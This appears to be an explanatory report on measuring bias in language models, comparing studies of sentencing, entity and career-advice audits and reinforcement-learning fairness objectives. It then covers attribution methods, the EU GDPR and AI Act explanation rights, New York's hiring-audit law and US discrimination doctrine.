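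In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) measured inconsistency and bias separately. They changed details in Chinese criminal cases, such as the defendant's sex, and asked 16 models for a prison sentence. Inconsistency was the share of cases in which the sentence changed, and bias was a systematic shift towards longer or shorter sentences for one group. More inconsistent models tended to be less biased, so choosing the model whose answers change least could mean choosing one that is systematically biased.

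The largest of the 2026 audits looked for steady preferences of this kind between public entities instead of private individuals. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) inserted the names of politicians, countries and companies into about 1,000 sentences for each of 12 classification tasks, and collected 1.9 billion data points from 16 open-weight models. The answer was meant to depend only on the rest of the sentence. For example, if a country's "funding claims collapsed when partners requested verification", the right label is "not credible", whether the country is Sweden or Algeria.

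The models favoured left-wing politicians over right-wing ones and Western countries over the Global South. The pattern held in English, Chinese and Russian, most strongly in English, but it could reverse between tasks. Israel, for example, scored above average in three tasks but well below average when the models had to identify breaches of international law. To check their artificial sentences, Elbouanani and colleagues compared the results with those from real news, social media posts and other texts. For two versions of Llama-3-70B, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.98. The audit did not cover open-ended answers.

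Three of these studies disagree about the effect of a model's size. Elbouanani and colleagues found more bias in larger models, Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found less unfairness in them, and Hu and colleagues found no significant effect. The different measures may account for this. For each sentence, the entity audit calculates

$$\delta=\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $s$ is the model's score for one entity, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation across all entities. Suppose there are only two countries. If the model always scores one of them 0.2 higher, their values of $\delta$ are +1 and −1. If the difference is always 0.002, the values are still +1 and −1. Averaged over many sentences, $\delta$ therefore shows how consistently a model favours a country, but not by how much. A larger model with weaker but steadier preferences would look worse on this measure and better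 on a count of reversed answers.

### Tone in career advice

In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B for differences in tone. They sent both models 30 requests for career advice, repeating each request for eight users who described themselves by age, gender and whether they were born in the United States. Neither model refused any request. GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might" and "perhaps", with younger men than with older women born in the United States. Llama's advice was less positive in sentiment for older immigrant women than for younger immigrant men.

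This is weak evidence of unequal treatment. The hedging difference is less than one word in an answer of about 150 words, and each user received only one answer to each request. Comparing sentiment and hedging for every pair of users in two models takes 112 tests, and chance alone would make five or six significant. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues highlight three. They did not correct for the number of tests, and they call their findings exploratory. A larger study would need repeated answers. It would also need human readers to judge the hedging, since an extra "might" can make advice more accurate as well as less confident.

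### How reinforcement learning widened the gaps

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, published by Meta researchers in October 2026, follows a small model through its training to see when differences arise, which audits of finished models do not show. The prompts in each labelled pair differ only in whether they mention a Black or a White person, or a woman or a man. Of the 2,582 pairs, the researchers labelled 1,737 invariant, meaning both people should get the same advice. They labelled 379 dependent, meaning the answers should differ, as with requests for notable female or male filmmakers. For the remaining 466, either approach was acceptable.

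They began with Qwen3-4B-Base and trained it on 10,000 examples that contained no references to people. The resulting model treated the groups alike but was not very helpful. To improve it, they used reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, a separate reward model scored their quality, and training made the better answers more likely. Their algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer only with the others for the same prompt:

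$$z_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

The researchers trained five versions of the model, one with ordinary GRPO and four with added measures against bias. Ordinary GRPO made the model more helpful but also produced the largest gap on DiscrimEval and the lowest ratings for equal treatment in free text.

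The reward model was part of the cause. When it scored identical answers under both prompts of a pair, it gave the higher reward to the White version in 69% of comparisons and to the male version in 74%. The average difference was about 0.24 for both race and gender. A constant difference has no effect in GRPO, because it raises all 16 rewards and their mean equally. But answers also scored higher under the prompt that had produced them, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender. The reward model therefore gave higher rewards to answers tailored to the group in the prompt, and GRPO trained the model to write them.

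After this training, when asked about finding a Medicare plan for a Black grandmother, the model recommended "culturally competent" support and mentioned disparities in care. For a White grandmother, it gave general guidance. Some readers might find the extra information useful, and the researchers accept that their labels involve contestable judgements about when a group is relevant.

### Four ways to train for equal treatment

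Each of the four added measures, or objectives, gave the model a reason to treat the two prompts of an invariant pair alike.

| Objective | What it encourages | Typical failure in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Response Matching | similar next-token probabilities under both prompts | inserts demographic phrases, after which the answers drift apart |
| Reward Symmetrization | answers that earn a high average reward across both prompts | adds whole paragraphs about gender or race |
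| Reward Expectation Matching | equal average rewards for the two prompts | frames one person's answer around identity |
| Transformed Reward Expectation Matching | equal average rewards when both sets of answers are scored under the same prompt | adds unrequested comments or disclaimers |

Response Matching adds a penalty when the two prompts give different probabilities for the next token after the same preceding text. Reward Symmetrization swaps words such as "she" and "he" in an answer, scores the new version under the other prompt and averages the two rewards. Averaging does not penalise a gap between the rewards, so an answer with rewards of 10 and 2, which average 6, scores higher than an answer with a reward of 5 under both prompts.

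Reward Expectation Matching penalises the gap itself, through the term

$$\tfrac12(\mu-\mu')^2,$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the average rewards of the answers to the two prompts. But the reward model can score the same answer differently under different prompts, so $\mu$ and $\mu'$ can differ even when the answers do not. The transformed version avoids this problem by comparing both sets of answers under one prompt at a time:

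$$\tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb E[r(x,y)]-\mathbb E[r(x,\tau(y'))]\bigr)^2+\tfrac12\bigl(\mathbb E[r(x',y')]-\mathbb E[r(x',\tau(y))]\bigr)^2.$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts, $y$ and $y'$ are the model's answers to them, $r$ is the reward, and $\tau$ swaps the gender or race words. If $x$ mentions a woman, the left-hand term compares the answers written for her with the answers written for a man, reworded to refer to a woman. If the reward model scores one prompt higher than the other, that difference affects both averages equally and cancels out.

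### Why matching the next token was not enough

Response Matching did well on forced-choice tests but much worse on free text. A forced-choice answer is usually a single token, so nearly equal probabilities for that token are enough to pass. In a long answer, small differences accumulate. If the two prompts lead to different tokens at 1% of positions, a one-token answer would match 99% of the time, but a 300-token answer would match in full only about 5% of the time ($0.99^{300}\approx0.05$).

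The penalty can also miss differences because it compares the prompts only after identical text. In one example, the model described the job of a female change-management executive and included the heading "Gender Expertise & Inclusion Champion". After that heading, a model would probably continue writing about gender under the male prompt too, so the penalty for the words that follow could stay small. But the model never wrote that heading for the male executive, and its answer about him explained why gender doesn't matter. For this pair, the divergence between next-token probabilities was only 0.007, compared with 0.26 between the finished answers.

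Other forced-choice results were misleading too. On BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes, the model trained with ordinary GRPO appeared less biased than the starting model, but its free-text answers had become less equal on every scale the researchers used.

### Slower growth of bias

The model trained with the transformed objective received the highest free-text ratings, kept most of the gain in helpfulness, and gave almost the same answers about the two grandmothers. But all four objectives only slowed the growth of bias, so every resulting model was more biased than the starting model.

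One reason differences remain after training is that it still rewarded tailored answers, and the objective only added a fairness term to offset this. Doubling the weight of that term reduced the DiscrimEval gap further but also lowered helpfulness and the free-text ratings. Two groups can also receive the same average reward but be treated unequally. If every answer for one group earns a reward of 5, while half the answers for the other earn 2 and half earn 8, the averages match but the second group gets much less reliable advice. The word swap is also limited because it does not change names or indirect cues.

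The free-text ratings are also limited because the three judge models each received one answer at a time and had to predict how it would have differed for the other group, without the other answer for comparison. A judge can detect an unnecessary comment about race, but it could easily miss a recommendation that only the other person received. Agreement between the judges was also only fair after correcting for chance.

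In a separate experiment, the researchers included dependent prompts in training and applied the objectives only to invariant pairs. The transformed objective preserved the quality of answers that should differ between groups, and again produced more equal free text than ordinary GRPO. But the DiscrimEval gap grew as much as with ordinary GRPO. The model also answered fewer forced-choice questions correctly when the right answer was to treat two groups differently.

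### Why OpenAI found the opposite

OpenAI's study of names in ChatGPT found that, on selected tasks, harmful stereotypes were 3 to 12 times as common before reinforcement learning as after it. In Meta's *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, reinforcement learning made bias worse. The models' starting points could explain much of the difference. OpenAI's models showed measurable stereotypes before reinforcement learning, while Meta's showed very little bias because the researchers had removed references to people from the examples they used before that stage.

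If a reward is highest for a moderate amount of tailoring, say 2 on some scale, training towards it would improve a model that starts at 10 and worsen one that starts at 0. An audit by Elbouanani and colleagues provides some support for this account, because the instruction-tuned models were less biased than the base models, although they favoured the same entities.

The studies also used different rewards and different definitions of bias. Meta's researchers used a public reward model for general answer quality, which was not specifically designed to promote equal treatment. OpenAI counted only harmful stereotypes, whereas Meta's judges also marked down disclaimers and unrequested comments. Training could reduce stereotypes while adding unrequested comments, in which case the two measures would give opposite results for the same model. To separate these explanations, researchers could apply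 the same reinforcement learning to an ordinary model and to one trained without references to people, then score each model with both measures.

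## Can these tests prove discrimination or satisfy a legal duty to explain?

Emma Clarke's name scored zero in the original job example, but her gender may still have made a difference. Suppose the employer submits the same application under the name James Clarke, and his name lowers the probability of a recommendation by 0.10 in every coalition. The probability for his full prompt is then 0.50, compared with 0.60 for hers. An auditor who ran attribution only on Emma's prompt would miss this gap.

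In another model, any name raises the probability by 0.05. Both names then get positive scores, but both applications get a probability of 0.65, so swapping the names doesn't change it.

Running attribution on both prompts helps, but the name's score can still understate the gap. In a third model, James's name lowers the probability by 0.10 only if the prompt also contains "led a team". The Shapley value splits this effect equally between the name and the phrase, so his name scores −0.05 and the score for "led a team" falls from 0.15 to 0.10.

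| Effect of the name | Score in Emma's prompt | Score in James's prompt | Emma's advantage after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "James" lowers every payoff by 0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Any name adds 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| "James" lowers the payoff by 0.10 only alongside "led a team" | 0 | −0.05 | 0.10 |

Both calculations start from the same empty prompt, so the differences between the two sets of scores add up to the full gap. In the third model, half of the gap appears as lower credit for "led a team", a phrase that has nothing to do with gender. The swap measures the whole gap with two prompts, while attribution on both applications takes 12. Attribution is more useful after a swap has found a gap, because the lower score for that phrase is a clue about where to look for the cause.

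### Schools, postcodes and other proxies

Even without a name, an application can reveal a person's group through a proxy, such as a school or postcode. Suppose a model lowers the probability of a recommendation by 0.10 for applicants from one postcode, where 80% of one ethnic group's applicants live but only 30% of another's. If the applications are otherwise alike, the average probabilities for the two groups differ by

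$$0.10\times(0.80-0.30)=0.05.$$

A name swap cannot detect this gap. Attribution can give the postcode a negative score, but the score would be the same if the postcode had no connection with ethnicity. To find the connection, the auditor needs data on the applicants or on who lives in the area. Many details in an application can also each act as a weak proxy. If ten details each lower the probability by 0.01, no single score looks suspicious, but together they lower it by 0.10.

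Correlated inputs also make the scores harder to trust, because SHAP can test unrealistic combinations. *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation* (Sheh, 2026), a set of slides for US insurance regulators, gives the example of a one-year-old who is six feet tall. Similarly, varying school independently of postcode can produce combinations that few real applicants have.

An auditor can swap the postcode itself to measure how much the model responds to it. Whether that response is discriminatory depends on the reason for using the postcode. For example, an employer might have a legitimate interest in travel time but could measure it directly. A developer can also build a model to look unbiased under explanation methods that work by changing the input.

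### Group bias in football comments

Researchers have also used attribution to study bias in people's language, which is a different task from testing whether a model treats people unequally. Kaeberlein and Alikanhi (2025), in *Reversing Causal Assumptions*, analysed 23,801 Reddit comments that American football fans posted during games. They trained a small classifier to predict from a comment how likely the fan's team was to win at that moment, then scored the words with leave-one-out, SHAP and LIME. The classifier reverses the real direction of cause and effect, since the state of the game influences the comments. They argue that the scores can still show which words fans use when their team is winning or losing.

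GPT-4o labelled whether fans were referring to their own team or to their opponents. Fans used words such as "mvp" and "love" mainly for their own team, and "garbage" and "horrible" mainly for opponents. This fits earlier research on hostility towards rival groups, but the evidence is weak. The classifier's mean squared error was 0.074, only slightly better than the 0.083 that always guessing 50% would give if the true win probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. In an earlier study, GPT-4o's group labels scored only 65.3 out of 100 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed and false labels.

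The comparison between groups also relied mainly on LIME rather than Shapley values, because the phrases scored with SHAP occurred too rarely. The study therefore gives little support for using Shapley values to detect bias between groups. It also did not test whether the classifier was biased, which would require comparing the classifier's outputs for two versions of a comment that differ only in which team they describe.

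### The European right to an explanation

A rejected applicant may want an explanation rather than proof of bias. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The main ruling on what this phrase means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

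A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, but the information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible.

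The Court added that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far changing her data would have changed the result, but it did not require one. An auditor can produce such an explanation by changing an input and running the model again. In Emma's case, the employer might report that the probability of a recommendation would have been 0.70 with six years' experience instead of 0.60 with five. The employer could not work this out from her Shapley value of 0.25 for experience.

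A gender swap would be relevant if the system used gender. In the Austrian case, a court-appointed expert listed date of birth, address and sex among the data that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. Someone who learns that a system used their sex can ask how the result would have differed if another sex had been recorded. The swap would test the direct effect of the recorded sex, but not the effect of proxies such as the address.

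It is less clear whether attribution describes the procedure "actually applied". Sheh classes SHAP as a post-hoc rationalisation, which fits the model's observed behaviour without claiming to give the underlying reason. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) also warns that an explanation may differ from how the system reached its result. The Court did not discuss post-hoc methods, but its ruling does not seem to exclude them, because information about the effect of changed data also describes behaviour rather than internal computation. To rely on attribution, the employer would at least have to test the same model, instructions and settings that produced the decision.

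A correct statement about what would have changed a decision can still mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant aged 32 who earns \$50,000 and has \$4,000 in her account. The bank tells her that she would have received the loan if she had \$14,000 in the account. She may assume that a larger balance would also work, and that the advice will still hold two years later when she has saved the money. Both assumptions can fail if the model is complex, because a further rise in one input or a small change in another can reverse the decision again.

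A company cannot avoid the duty to explain simply by claiming a trade secret. If it believes an explanation would reveal one, it must give the protected information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

### Article 86 and the 2026 postponement

The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023, the Court ruled that these include a credit score on which another company's decision heavily depends. But the right may not apply when an employer reads the model's assessment and makes an independent judgement.

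The AI Act's *Article 86* covers more of these cases. It applies when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

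In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) say that the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. They think the right extends in principle to any use that could substantially influence the outcome. They also argue that an employer cannot escape the duty to explain by claiming to have used a high-risk system only for a minor task. But they think Article 86 does not apply if the provider's system qualifies for an exemption from the high-risk category.

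Attribution could help identify the main elements of the model's assessment, but not the assessment's role in the employer's decision. To show that role, the employer needs records of what the recruiter read, whether the recruiter could overrule the model and how often the recruiter did so. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks SHAP among the best methods for faithfulness and robustness under Article 86. Its scores, from 1 to 5, are ordinal and depend on context. They allow methods to be compared, but do not show that even the best would satisfy a court.

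It is also unclear whether applicants can use the right yet. The parts of the AI Act that lawmakers had not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026. Shortly before, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the main high-risk rules, which now start on 2 December 2027 for recruitment systems. It did not amend Article 86. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, describes the delay as limited to Chapter III of the Act. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on this reading the right has applied since August.

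There are two arguments against that reading. First, Article 86 depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is among the postponed rules. Second, the Act generally exempts systems placed on the market before the high-risk rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exempts private employers' existing recruitment systems from the whole Act, including Article 86. The text does not resolve the conflict, so an employer who refused an explanation because of the postponement would be taking a risk. The delay does not affect the GDPR right, though White & Case reported in August 2026 that separate proposals to amend the GDPR were still under negotiation.

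The postponed rules include providers' duties to detect and correct bias. But the Omnibus already allows providers and users of AI systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary for detecting bias. One condition is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. A test with invented names needs no sensitive data about real applicants, but a search for proxies usually requires such data because the auditor has to compare the inputs or outcomes of real people from different groups.

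### Impact ratios in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a different kind of evidence. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{group's selection rate}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}.$$

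If a tool recommends 24% of women and 30% of men, the ratio for women is 0.80. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these. The city sets no pass mark, although federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact.

Neither attribution nor a name swap produces this ratio. It is normally calculated from real applicants' results, which allows it to detect the combined effect of proxies. But it doesn't hold qualifications constant, so a low ratio doesn't show that the model treats equally qualified people differently.

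An employer needs a name-swap test as well as the impact ratio, because a ratio of 1 can also hide unequal treatment. Suppose women's applications are stronger on average, and the model would recommend 36% of them if they carried men's names. With women's names it recommends 30%, the same share as for the men. The impact ratio is 1, but swapping the names on the women's applications would reveal a gap of 6 percentage points.

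The law covers tools that produce a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation. A model that recommends an interview fits that definition more clearly than one that only describes an applicant's strengths and weaknesses. If recruiters base decisions on those written assessments, an audit of the model's explicit recommendations would miss part of the process.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

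US federal employment law distinguishes two types of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected attribute such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a practice that appears neutral but disadvantages one group, without showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. A disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent.

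A name swap is most relevant to disparate treatment. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court described a common test of causation as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. A counterfactual pair does almost the same with a model. The law protects men as well as women, and White as well as Black applicants, so the gaps favouring women and Black candidates in recent hiring audits could also matter legally.

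However, an average gap does not show why a particular person was rejected. Suppose the model withholds a recommendation in 50% of James's assessments and 40% of Emma's, and the employer rejects James after a negative assessment. The share of his negative assessments that would have been positive under Emma's name could be anywhere from 20% to 100%, depending on how the random outcomes under the two names are paired. A claimant may not need to establish the true share, because under the main federal statute, showing that sex was a motivating factor can be enough to establish a violation, although the remedies may then be limited.

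The test also measures the model's behaviour, not the employer's intent, so a court would have to decide whether using the model amounted to intentional discrimination. Evidence that the employer knew about the gap and kept using the model could therefore matter as much as the gap itself.

A disparate impact claim starts with a difference in outcomes between real groups of applicants. A name swap cannot measure this difference, because it holds constant the schools, careers and addresses through which a neutral practice may affect a group. Attribution can suggest which requirement contributes most to the difference. An auditor can then remove or replace that requirement and measure whether the difference shrinks. This could help a claimant identify the practice responsible or an alternative with less impact, but it would not show whether the original requirement was necessary for the job.

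A rule that passes a counterfactual fairness test may still be illegal. In an earlier example, a college subtracted 5 points from one group's test scores to correct for an unfair advantage. US law forbids employers to adjust employment test scores this way on the basis of race or sex. An employer would need another remedy, such as a test that does not give one group the advantage.

An executive order in April 2025 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order cannot repeal a statute, so it does not by itself prevent applicants from bringing their own claims.

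### What an audit report has to state

A defensible report has to connect its conclusion to a specific system and a specific comparison. For a test of gender in interview recommendations, the main entries might be:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Does a woman's or a man's name change how often the model recommends an interview? |
| System | model version, full instructions, settings and test dates |
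| Cue | 50 women's and 50 men's names, matched for age and class |
| Applications | 40 real applications from the relevant occupation, with personal details removed |
| Controls | repeated runs, light paraphrases and versions without a name |
| Outcome | a recommendation in the last sentence, with a sample checked by people |
| Result | both recommendation rates, the gap and its confidence interval |
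| Other comparisons | every group and outcome tested, with a correction for multiple tests |
| Not tested | dialect, schools, postcodes and combinations of gender and race |
| Use | what the recruiter sees and who makes the decision |

The confidence interval has to allow for variation between names and applications as well as between runs. Generating 1,000 assessments of a single application would give a precise result for that application but little information about others. The auditor should also record, before seeing the results, which differences would be justified and how large a gap would matter. Otherwise the auditor could choose a standard already known to be one the model passes.

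If the report includes attribution, it also has to define the parts, baseline and payoff, and give the estimation error. It should state that the scores are neither a prediction of the effect of an extra year's experience nor a test for gender bias.

Günther and colleagues propose attaching such instructions to explanations on explanation cards, which make the provider responsible for stating the limits. Their example card tells a loan applicant to increase her savings to 100 German marks. It says that the advice still holds if she saves more, provided she does not open a checking account, and that her housing does not affect the prediction. It also warns that changing jobs could alter the result. The card describes a decision tree, whose rules make such limits easier to establish. With a language model, an employer can usually report only the changes it has tested.

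An auditor should report only what the tests showed, for example that the model recommended applicants with women's names more often in these tests. Another auditor can check that finding with the same prompts and saved answers. Whether the employer discriminated is a legal question that also depends on how the employer used those answers and which law applies.
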